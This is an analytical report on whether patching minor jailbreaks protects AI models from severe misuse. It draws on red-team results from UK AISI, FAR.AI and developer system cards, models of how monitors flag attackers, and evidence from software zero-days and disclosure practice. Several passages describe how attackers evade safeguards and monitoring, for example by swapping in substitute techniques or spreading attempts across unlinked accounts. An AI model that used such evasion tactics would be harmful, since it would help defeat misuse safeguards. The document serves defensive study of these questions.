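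But if the attacker can choose among three interchangeable techniques for each part, the developer has to close all three to deny the attacker that part. The chance of doing so is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the chance of blocking the attack falls to 1−0.973⁵, or 13%.

Attackers seem to have many alternatives when one jailbreak is patched. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by changing the style of their prompts. Piercosma Bisconti, who worked on the project, said the style they chose was only one example and that nearly any other could work.

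| Chance of closing each technique | Attack blocked, no substitutes | Attack blocked, three interchangeable techniques per part |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 13% |
| 60% | 99% | 70% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

When attackers can switch to another weakness, the first patches achieve little and later ones achieve much more. Raising the share of weaknesses patched from 30% to 60% raises the chance of blocking the attack from 13% to 70%. A developer who stops after patching a few minor jailbreaks may therefore gain almost no protection. This pattern may partly explain why FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two.

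The same reasoning applies to the cost of a search. Sixty techniques can form about 5.5 million combinations of five. If a developer blocks 39 of the techniques, the remaining 21 can form only about 20,000 combinations, or one in 268 of the original number. If the working combinations were spread evenly, a search that used to cost $58 would then cost about $15,600. Blocking two thirds of the known techniques could in principle produce a gap as large as the one between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 without any other improvement, though an attacker with a large budget could still pay for the search.

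The model assumes that patches succeed or fail independently, which is probably wrong in two ways.

Some developers fix nearly everything people report, and others fix almost nothing. If a developer has a 30% chance of closing all five parts and otherwise closes none, the attack is blocked only 30% of the time, even if the attacker has no substitutes for the closed parts. The 83% figure is correct only if each part has an independent 30% chance of being closed.

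Dependence between techniques helps the defender when the techniques are substitutes for each other. If a patch for one technique also blocks the two that could replace it, the three effectively count as one, and the chance of blocking the attack rises from 13% back to 83%. The Rapid Response results suggest that patches often block close variants of a known attack. A patch broad enough to cover a technique's substitutes therefore protects far better than one that blocks only the reported prompt.

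The model is also too optimistic because it is based on the assumption that an attack needs all its parts. Barton-Cooper's prompt was still about half as effective on Gemini 2.5 Pro without its most important component, and another component had no effect anywhere. Patching one part may therefore only weaken an attack, which may still get the one answer the attacker wants. The model also leaves out new techniques, which appear while the developer is patching the old ones.

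### Patches, new layers or better training

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have resisted FAR.AI's attacks because their developers patched known techniques, added new classifiers or improved refusal training. None of these comparisons was designed to separate those causes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* credits more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, so some developers may already have patched attacks like those on the leaderboard.

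Barton-Cooper counted empty replies to estimate how often a developer's outer filters blocked a request. The filters appeared to block about half of the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 but none of those to Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 still resisted his prompt completely, so its training was probably enough to stop that attack without a filter. Empty replies are an imperfect measure, though, because a filter can also send a short refusal.

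Results from Meta's models suggest the opposite. Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download and run without external filters, answered 99% of the requests sent with his prompt. For the newer Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's systems blocked 64% of those requests with reasoning off. With reasoning on, they blocked every request, with or without the jailbreak. A patch for his particular prompt wouldn't have blocked the requests sent without it, so Meta appears to have added a layer that recognises dangerous subjects.

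Changing a setting can make as much difference as a patch. Turning on reasoning cut the attack success rate on Kimi K2.5 from 99% to 24%, although it slightly raised the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a similar effect in Cisco's tests of 15 models. Attackers who could continue the conversation after a refusal succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and about half as often with it on. In the same tests, five families of attack accounted for most of the outcomes, but models differed enormously in how well they resisted each one. We therefore can't tell which models have closed a weakness, or how, just from knowing that an attack uses it.

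In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that it took five hours to get models to help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. If general patches for jailbreak techniques provided most of the protection, the difference would probably be smaller, because attackers can use many of the same techniques for either purpose. Dedicated safeguards for biology are a more likely explanation.

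The time needed to jailbreak some models also rose from ten minutes to seven hours in about six months. Better capabilities don't seem to explain such gains, since a model's capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering investment, which could mean patches, new layers of defense or both.

Patching a jailbreak technique should weaken only the attacks that use it, whereas a classifier for a particular subject should weaken every attack on that subject. Franco's result of zero for exploit development on both Fable models seems more likely to come from subject-specific safeguards or training than from patches, because it covers different families of attack. FAR.AI could test the effect of patches by rerunning the same attacks after a developer patches a few minor jailbreaks. If only the combinations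 containing the patched techniques stopped working, the patches would be responsible.

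## How attackers adapt to patched systems

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can alter it, search for a new one, move to a less protected model or give up. The public gains most from a patch if the attacker gives up, and may gain nothing if the attacker moves to a model that would help them just as much. Developers usually can't tell whether an attacker has moved or given up, because either way the attacker stops appearing in their logs. Most of the evidence on adaptation therefore comes from expert testers, whose job is to keep trying to break the model.

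### Altering a jailbreak that no longer works

After a patch, an attacker's easiest option is usually to alter the old jailbreak. In the Rapid Response tests, patches generally held up less well against altered attacks. Anthropic reports that government testers built software that improves an attack step by step and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

This is some of the best evidence that a weak jailbreak can lead to a severe one. But "less effective" may only mean that the original worked less often, and it may still have unlocked something dangerous. Patching weak jailbreaks also protects more when only a few of them make good starting points, because attackers with hundreds to choose from can start from another one.

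OpenAI runs regression tests, which check that known jailbreaks stay blocked on a new model. These tests guard against old jailbreaks working again, as one family appeared to on Fable 5.1, but not against altered versions of them.

### How long experts need to find a new one

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models from most of the leading developers. Davies, whose team there has done this testing for two years, says they have jailbroken every model they tried. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also says every system tested remains open to some form of bypass. However, the time the testers needed has changed a great deal.

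| Model | Time UK AISI needed | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in Davies's comparison | About 10 minutes | A public jailbreak still worked |
| Model released six months later | Over 7 hours | A new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hours for single exchanges, days for long tasks | A jailbreak of unstated breadth |
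| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. That matches the first two rows. But the ten-minute figure is so low because the testers already knew a public attack that worked. Much of the increase may therefore come from having to find a jailbreak rather than reuse one. This is encouraging for patching, since blocking public jailbreaks can add several hours of work even for experts, though Davies credits investment in safeguards more broadly.

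The time needed to jailbreak models has not clearly risen since. Safeguards may have stopped improving, or attackers may have improved just as fast. Davies had expected attackers to keep pace because his own team built more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. Automated search for jailbreaks improved in 2026, and in February UK AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The rows are also hard to compare because the same model can take hours to jailbreak in one domain and minutes in another.

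The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acts over many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version, so nobody outside the company could say how much the updates had helped.

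### Several rounds of patching on GPT-5.6 Sol

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about patching because UK AISI reported its jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and UK AISI then attacked it again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. Some remained effective throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

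In these rounds, patching severe jailbreaks didn't stop the same team from finding more. Patching minor ones would probably not have done better. The later jailbreaks may still have been harder to find, but the card gives no times for individual rounds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak of this model, which may be one of UK AISI's, but they don't say who found it.

UK AISI had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. It could read the policy's exact wording and the reasoning of the model that OpenAI uses to judge dangerous answers, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Someone without that access would probably need much longer, but a well-funded hostile group could keep trying for months.

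OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks was much larger but apparently less productive. It used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. The company tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of tasks involving real software flaws. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time, which fell to 0% after further work.

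That 0% applies to one attack, and UK AISI's experts found others within hours. FAR.AI's search of known techniques had also found no universal jailbreak on this model. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence that a skilled person would also fail.

The CyberGym scores also suggest that a jailbroken model can remain competent enough to be dangerous. Two earlier jailbreaks greatly reduced Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's CyberGym score barely fell when it was jailbroken. UK AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities.

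OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also says the improvement extends to longer tasks. These tests use attacks that OpenAI already has, so they can't show how long UK AISI would need to find a new one.

OpenAI hired four private organisations to attack GPT-5.6 Sol for more than a month, and it says many such testers build up their techniques over successive launches. Patching gives practice to persistent attackers as well as the developer's staff, and those attackers learn what the developer tends to miss.

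### Hours to jailbreak Fable 5, but no universal jailbreak

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But CNAS cites Anthropic's launch report on the model for its account of UK AISI's jailbreak, including the hours and days in the table, so Anthropic presumably knew of that jailbreak when it made its statement.

Both reports can be true. CNAS describes how long a task the UK AISI jailbreak could keep working on, but doesn't call the jailbreak universal. A jailbreak might work throughout a long attack on one kind of target and fail on most other cyber requests. UK AISI may also have tested an earlier version of the safeguards, which Anthropic improved before launch. The difference in breadth seems the simpler explanation, but the public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

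In the launch report, Anthropic calls jailbreaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Experts did it in hours, so the description is odd unless it means difficult for people without their skill and access.

By September, Anthropic's wording had changed from "universal" to "critical". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for either that model or Fable 5. A jailbreak can be universal without being critical. Anthropic's draft scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if it is secret, so one known only to UK AISI could be very powerful and still fall short of the top level.

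Other testers had less success with Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it, sent over 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

Fable 5.1 may be harder to break than Fable 5, or UK AISI may be better at breaking models. The two models were about equally robust in Anthropic's own automated test, which favours the second explanation. A developer that hires only moderately good testers could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model is safe because those testers failed to break it.

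### Why a slower search still helps

Even if experts can eventually break every system, an attacker who needs more attempts has more chances to get caught. Suppose a monitor has a 0.5% chance of flagging each attempt, and the developer can link all the attempts to one person. If the flags are independent, the chance that none of *n* attempts is flagged is 0.995ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of going unnoticed |
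|---|---|
| 25 | 88% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 400 | 13% |
| 1,000 | Under 1% |

A monitor that detects only one attempt in 200 will still catch almost everyone who needs 1,000 attempts, but someone who succeeds within 50 will probably escape. Each patch that forces attackers to make more attempts therefore gives the monitor more chances to catch them.

The calculation depends heavily on whether the developer can link the attempts to one attacker. If the same 1,000 attempts came from 20 accounts that the developer couldn't connect, the monitor would flag about four accounts and the other 16 would continue. OpenAI lets companies that build products on its models attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

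A developer also can't ban everyone it flags. Anthropic's newest published classifier design flagged 0.05% of ordinary exchanges. At that rate, an innocent user with 1,000 exchanges has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. If the developer waits for three flags before acting, it catches 88% of attackers who make 1,000 attempts and only 1.4% of equally active innocent users. But with 100,000 such innocent users, that is still 1,400 people whom someone has to tell apart from the attackers.

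When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. The company can then block more of the account's requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend the account. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests and gives the monitors more context so they can detect abuse spread over several conversations.

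Monitoring is most useful while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, because failed attempts are easy to detect. A finished jailbreak may evade the same monitoring, and an attacker who gets one from somebody else skips the search and its failed attempts.

An attacker may need the same jailbreak to work many times. OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

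An attacker's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the attack only if one failure ends it. If an attack takes 30 exchanges and the attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time, the chance of getting through all 30 without a failure is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if the attacker can retry after each block, completing the 30 exchanges takes about 33 attempts on average, and that number rises in proportion to the length of the task. Closing accounts after repeated blocks makes the exponential case more realistic, because failures can then end the attack.

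### Moving to a less protected model

An attacker who finds one model too hard to jailbreak can try another. Davies says his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours for others. FAR.AI's cost estimates showed an even larger gap. It makes sense for attackers to use the easier model unless they need something only the best-protected one can do.

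One company's patch protects the public less when attackers can switch to a competitor's model. Suppose 100 people misuse a model, and a patch leads 50 of them to move to a competitor and 30 to give up. The developer sees misuse fall by 80%, but if the competitor's model is equally useful, total misuse falls by only 30%. The developer has no logs from the competitor, so it could honestly report the 80% figure.

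When a patch drives attackers to another model, it does more good if that model is less capable. An attacker who moves from a model that can write new exploits to one that can only explain old ones loses an important capability. This displacement therefore matters least when the patched model is far more capable than its competitors, and more as they catch up.

Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, but only four of those sessions ended in a working exploit. In all four, a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts, while Fable 5.1 supplied only material that its safeguards permit. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little and a patch would achieve little. However, the card reports no test of the weaker model alone on the same tasks.

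Developers also build some displacement into their products. Anthropic's Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. This is reasonable for a programmer who has triggered a classifier by mistake, and it is safe if the weaker model can't do much harm. Developers have to reassess that risk as their weaker models improve.

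Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest part of the problem. Davies has seen much less progress in protecting models that attackers can modify directly to remove the safeguards. The developer can't close an attacker's account or patch a copy that someone has already downloaded. If the attacker runs the model privately, the developer also has no logs, so the flagging calculation doesn't apply.

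The main remaining barriers for attackers who use open-weight models are the models' ability and the cost of running them. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was already close to Mythos at writing browser exploits, though it is expensive to run. Closing a jailbreak of a commercial model may therefore protect the public only until an open-weight model can give the same help cheaply. This delay is sometimes long enough for defenders to find and fix the flaws that attackers would have used.

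### Who gives up

A more optimistic view is that this adaptation matters little because most people won't bother. ARI argues that security in general works by deterrence. Defenders can't remove every weakness, so they make attacks difficult, expensive or risky enough that only the most determined people continue. A burglar can easily break a window, but one who does it repeatedly has to deal with alarms and the police.

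ARI itself points out a weakness in the comparison. Layers of safeguards make jailbreaking harder and more expensive, but they don't make punishment more likely. A burglar may go to prison, while someone who fails to jailbreak a chatbot usually risks losing an account.

Some dangerous people aren't deterred by the effort that jailbreaking takes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. A group that runs such training has decided that the effort is worthwhile, and it can teach all its members what one of them learns. Some former members said the group would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

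These cases don't disprove the claim that most attackers give up. People who quit after three prompts leave nothing for a journalist or investigator to document, so almost all documented attackers are people who persisted. The cases also don't show that either group got past the strongest safeguards or got help it couldn't have found elsewhere.

Even if safeguards deter most would-be attackers, the few who remain may account for most of the danger. Deterring 95 of 100 attackers would reduce expected harm by 95% if all 100 were equally dangerous, but by only 50% if the other five were responsible for half the expected harm.

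Deterrence should work better against attackers who need a lot of help. In biology, OpenAI worries mainly about novices, who would probably need specific advice each time a step went wrong. Frequent refusals and account closures would slow them down at every stage. In cybersecurity, it also aims to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected systems. These attackers may well give up after a few days of failed attempts. A week of searching for a jailbreak would hardly deter a government hacking unit, which has salaried staff and may need help with only one difficult step.

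Making jailbreaks hard to find also protects the public only while each attacker has to find their own. One expert may spend a week finding a universal jailbreak and then publish it, after which anybody can use it in minutes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of accepting permanent secrecy agreements, and that Anthropic has warned that people might sell jailbreaks on a black market. A quick patch is particularly useful once a jailbreak has spread, even if it covers only the published technique, because most of the people who copied the jailbreak can't find another, though the expert probably can.

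## What software security and accident research show about fixing small failures

Software companies were patching flaws against persistent attackers long before AI jailbreaks existed, and researchers have tested whether those patches make later attacks harder. Much of the evidence concerns zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker releases a patch. If a zero-day closely resembles a flaw the maker had already patched, a better patch for the earlier flaw might have fixed both.

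### Zero-days that resemble patched flaws

Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, looked for ones that resembled earlier flaws. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that 25% of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws already made public. That was 6 out of 24, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021), and in some cases attackers only had to change a line or two of code to get a working exploit again. Stone said of the 2021 zero-days that attackers were still succeeding with the same bug patterns and techniques (The Hacker News, 2022). Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days from 2022, or 41%, were variants of earlier flaws.

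Google suggests that defenders may also have become better at recognising variants, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that patches got worse. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports that combining Google's records with those of its security firm Mandiant raised the number of zero-days for 2022 by 21 to 62. The share of variants falls to 27% if none of the extra zero-days were variants and rises to 61% if all of them were. The latest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 zero-days in 2025 but gives no share for variants.

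These figures are weaker evidence about minor flaws than they seem. Eight of the 17 variants resembled flaws that attackers had already exploited as zero-days in 2020 or 2021, so the earlier flaws were also severe. Two others are closer to the case of a minor jailbreak, because a crash or a failure in testing had revealed the earlier bug.

Developers also can't use the 41% to estimate how often a patch will matter. It is the share of zero-days that were variants of known flaws, and the share of known flaws that later lead to a zero-day is far smaller. One US government index added 1,307 flaws in 2002 alone. Even if people had found only that many in 2022, about 1.3% of them would have been enough to account for 17 variants.

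### What a complete patch would have stopped

Google calls a patch complete if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch leaves no way to exploit the flaw, and a comprehensive one covers every place where the same flaw occurs. Google often sees software makers block only the route that a sample exploit took, much as a jailbreak patch does when it overfits.

In January 2018, a Project Zero researcher found several instances of one kind of memory error in Internet Explorer's scripting engine. Stone (2020) describes four zero-days that followed between December 2018 and February 2020, all variants of each other and all exploited by the same attacker. Each time one was patched, the attacker could still use a close variant.

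Old patches can also stop working. WebKit, Apple's browser engine, received a fix for one flaw in 2013, but a later change undid the fix in 2016, and attackers exploited the flaw in 2022. Stone (2022) estimates that fuller patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days found in the first half of 2022. The estimate covers only those particular exploits, and attackers might have found others, though probably with more work.

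Software makers have had some of their clearest successes by changing the design instead of fixing flaws one by one. About half of the known exploitable bugs in Google's Chrome browser involved a program using memory it had already released. Google built in a general defense against these bugs, announced in 2022, and none of the eight Chrome zero-days in 2023 was of that kind. Stone and colleagues report that 2023 was the first year without one since Google began seeing Chrome zero-days. Anthropic made a similar change when it replaced two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together.

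Attackers moved from browsers to other targets. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, but the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100, and nearly half are now in business software and equipment. Charrier and colleagues think the browser defenses are working, but also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding.

The same review describes a case in which old patches protected people from a new flaw. In late 2025, Google obtained an exploit for a SonicWall device that staff use to connect to their company's network. The exploit combined two flaws that SonicWall had already patched with a new one. The new flaw gave full control of the device only to an attacker who was already inside it, so the exploit used an older flaw to get in. Anyone who had installed the earlier patches was safe from this exploit before SonicWall knew about the new flaw. An attacker with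 another way in could still have used the new flaw.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Patching might also help by leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence of this effect in the 2003 version of a US government index of flaws and found very little.

If a program has fewer flaws left to find as it ages, people should find fewer each quarter. Rescorla found no significant decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000. The rate of discovery clearly declined only for the 1999 group.

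Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a curve in which discoveries declined over time. Rescorla thinks the curve exaggerates how quickly flaws run out, partly because a program released two years ago can't yet have yielded a five-year-old flaw. Even on that curve, finding half of a program's flaws would take about 2.8 years (he also gives figures of 2.5 and about 3.5 years). Finding half of the severe flaws would take about 3.1 years, so they were not running out any faster than the rest.

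The number of flaws may explain this. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004), commenting on Rescorla's work, gives a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of code. A program of 30 million lines would have 10,000 of them. If its maker fixed 100 a year, 99% would remain after the first year.

Andy Ozment, then at the University of Cambridge, objected that the index often had the wrong dates for when a flaw entered a program and when somebody found it, and that it didn't show how many people were looking. He dated each flaw himself from the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose makers advertise its security. *Milk or Wine* (2006), by Ozment and Schechter, used a larger data set covering 7.5 years and fifteen versions of the system. Of the flaws people reported in that time, 62% predated the first version studied. The paper reports strong statistical evidence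 that people found these old flaws less and less often.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, but today's programmers didn't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

A drop in reports can also mean that fewer people are working on the problem. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so the number of fixes partly reflects how many people are working on them.

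Depletion looks most plausible for old code that nobody changes, and about 61% of OpenBSD's lines had stayed the same since before the study began. AI models have no comparably stable part. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and a weakness that looks nearly fixed in one version may return in the next. A developer mainly carries over its collection of known attacks and the training examples made from them.

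No one can count the jailbreaks left in a model, either. A programmer can identify a faulty line of code as one flaw, but it is unclear whether changing two words in a jailbreak makes it a different one. The closest equivalent to Rescorla's curve would be a plot of how many hours equally skilled testers need to find a new jailbreak after each round of patches.

### How often two people find the same flaw

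A patch denies an attacker something only if the attacker has found the flaw or would have found it. Rescorla turned this into a test of whether a well-meaning researcher should report a flaw at all. Reporting has a cost, because attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement or the patch, and many users are slow to update. Call the damage from that period C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, no damage follows unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, with probability p. The attacker then does some damage in secret, C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway and causes C_pub as well. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

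p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose secret use of a flaw would cause 25 units of damage and the period after disclosure would cause 100. Reporting the flaw is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone else will find it is above 100/125, or 80%. If a program has a nearly endless supply of flaws and people find them at random, that chance is close to zero, and Rescorla concluded that reporting may do more harm than good.

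In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to estimate how often different people independently find the same flaw. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited outside finders, 14 (7.7%) were found independently by at least two people before the patch came out. The real rate must be higher, because attackers who find a flaw don't report it to Microsoft. Slow patching also gives a second person more time to find a flaw, and Microsoft took over a year to patch three of the 14.

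Rescorla's and Ozment's numbers are closer than their conclusions. Rescorla's pooled curve, which he considered too generous, implies that somebody would rediscover about 6% of flaws within three months, roughly how long Microsoft usually took to release a patch. Ozment showed that p isn't negligible, but his 7.7% is far below 80%. If another 7.7% of the remaining flaws were rediscovered every three months, reaching 80% would take five years.

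In its review of 2022, Google reports that separate attackers and defenders seem to be finding the same vulnerabilities more often, though it can't measure the rate. It infers this from cases such as two exploits that use the same zero-day. Fixing a zero-day in a popular product is therefore increasingly likely to break someone else's exploit too.

Different people can often find the same flaw even when there are a huge number of flaws, because they don't search at random. They use similar tools, look at the same critical parts of a program, and all start hunting for a new kind of flaw once somebody describes it. Of 10,000 flaws, for example, ten might be so obvious that they account for half of everything people find. If 20 attackers each find one flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds a given obvious flaw is 64%, compared with about 0.1% for a given obscure flaw. So fixing an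 obvious flaw will probably take it away from at least one attacker who had found it, but fixing an obscure one almost certainly won't.

Different jailbreakers also seem to find the same attacks. Soon after Barton-Cooper wrote his universal jailbreak, another person independently wrote a similar prompt, even though the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. A developer that receives reports of the same minor jailbreak from three unconnected people has good reason to patch it before one that took a specialist a month to find.

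AI may make it more common for different people to find the same flaw independently. Google reported in 2026 that it had identified the first zero-day exploit it believes an attacker developed with AI. Attackers and defenders who search with similar models may well find similar flaws, but this is a guess.

### Faster fixes and faster attacks

According to Ozment's summary of a study by Arora and colleagues, publishing a flaw immediately made software makers release patches faster and more likely to release one at all. It also increased attacks on the flaw, which might otherwise not have been attacked, so the public could still end up worse off. In a separate model, the same researchers found that neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy was best, and that companies without a deadline patched too slowly. The model assumes that attackers become more likely to find the flaw as time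 passes, which is one reason Ozment thought his 7.7% figure mattered.

Attackers now seem to exploit published flaws sooner than they used to. Charrier and colleagues describe a shrinking delay between the disclosure of a flaw and its widespread use by several groups linked to China, but they don't quantify it.

Attackers often don't need to wait for a flaw to be disclosed. Mandiant analysed 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers used 97 of them (70%) before a patch existed, up from 62% in the two previous years. Patching those 97 flaws quickly could limit the damage but couldn't prevent the first attacks.

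Even a finished patch may take months to reach users. In July 2022, a researcher told Google's Android team about a flaw in a graphics chip used in many phones. The team decided not to fix it, because it considered the problem specific to certain devices, and passed the report to ARM, the chip's designer. ARM released a fix in October, and in November Google discovered attackers exploiting the flaw. Android didn't include the fix until April 2023, so for six months most affected users couldn't install it.

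### The same sum for a hosted model

A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have this problem. When Anthropic deployed its new classifier for Fable 5, it replaced the old one for every user at once. Rescorla wrote that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive, and that finding flaws might be worthwhile if companies could fix them without revealing them. Outsiders can't compare the old and new versions of a hosted classifier to find what changed, as they can with a software patch, though attackers can still probe it.

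His inequality gives quite different answers when the damage after disclosure is small. In these examples, the damage figures are invented.

| | Damage in secret | Cost after disclosure | Chance of rediscovery needed to justify a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that users update slowly | 25 | 100 | 80% |
| Hosted model | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Hosted model whose patch also blocks harmless requests | 25 | 6 | 19% |
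| Minor jailbreak of a hosted model | 0 | 6 | No chance is high enough |

Even Ozment's minimum of 7.7% would justify the patch with the second row's numbers. The third row includes wrongful refusals among the patch's downsides. A faulty software update annoys the people who install it, but users of a hosted model can't decline an overcautious classifier, which affects all of them immediately.

The last row matters most here. A minor jailbreak causes almost no damage in secret, so blocking it isn't worth any real drawback unless the patch also stops something dangerous. Rediscovery doesn't change this, because a harmless jailbreak stays harmless however many people find it. The patch's value depends on whether the same weakness would also let through a request for dangerous help.

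A company can instantly update only the models on its own servers. If the same technique works on a competitor's model, or on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, publishing the technique exposes those models to attack.

### Minor accidents and deaths

Accident researchers have long disagreed about whether minor and major accidents share causes. Heinrich claimed that they do, which would mean that a company could prevent deaths by fixing the causes of minor injuries. Critics found that reducing minor injuries need not reduce deaths.

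A workplace's minor injuries can fall sharply without any fall in deaths, even if some of those injuries are warnings of something worse. Suppose a factory has 1,000 minor injuries a year, 900 from slips and 100 from an unguarded machine that also causes all the deaths. Better flooring might prevent 800 slips, which would reduce minor injuries by 80% but prevent no deaths. A guard that halved the machine accidents would reduce minor injuries by only 5%, but it could halve the deaths. A manager who looked only at the total would choose the flooring, because the total doesn't show which injuries come from the machine.

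A developer that counts closed jailbreak reports can make the same mistake. If 900 of 1,000 reports concern role-play that produces swearing, and severe jailbreaks mostly rely on some other technique, closing the 900 improves the count without reducing the danger. The developer could check for this by sorting reports by technique instead of by what the user requested. If severe and minor jailbreaks use much the same techniques, the minor reports are a good place to look for dangerous weaknesses. But fixing minor jailbreaks won't remove a technique that appears often in severe ones and rarely in minor ones.

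Sorting failures by cause is harder for jailbreaks than for accidents or software bugs. An accident investigator can examine the machine, and a programmer can trace two exploits to the same line of code. With a language model, two prompts that look alike may succeed for different reasons, as Kirch and colleagues' probes suggested. A more reliable check than comparing prompts is to take the trick from each minor report, use it to ask for something dangerous, and see whether the model answers.

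## How staged disclosure policies work

Staged disclosure is a way to get a report of a flaw to the right staff at the developer without helping attackers. The finder tells the developer first, and more people learn about the flaw as the risk falls. Once the right staff have a report of a minor jailbreak, they can check whether the same trick also unlocks something dangerous. Software companies and researchers settled on staged disclosure after a long struggle, but AI companies have no common practice for jailbreaks. Depending on the company and the subject, the finder may get an open reporting channel, a contract that forbids them to describe the jailbreak, or an automated reply.

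### From private report to publication

The stages in this table combine the terms of existing programmes with proposals from CNAS and from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. No developer seems to follow every stage.

| Stage | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The developer | The prompt, the model's answers and how to repeat the result |
| Acknowledgement | The reporter | That staff have the report |
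| Grading | The reporter | The severity grade and the reasons for it |
| Notice | Other affected developers and government agencies | Enough about the technique to test for it, and the grade |
| Embargo | Nobody new | Nothing further while developers work on a fix |
| Fix | The reporter | That a patch is in place, ideally with a chance to test it |
| High-level publication | The public | Which models were vulnerable, how severely, and how long the fix took |
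| Fuller release or permanent withholding | Vetted researchers, the public or nobody | The technique in detail |

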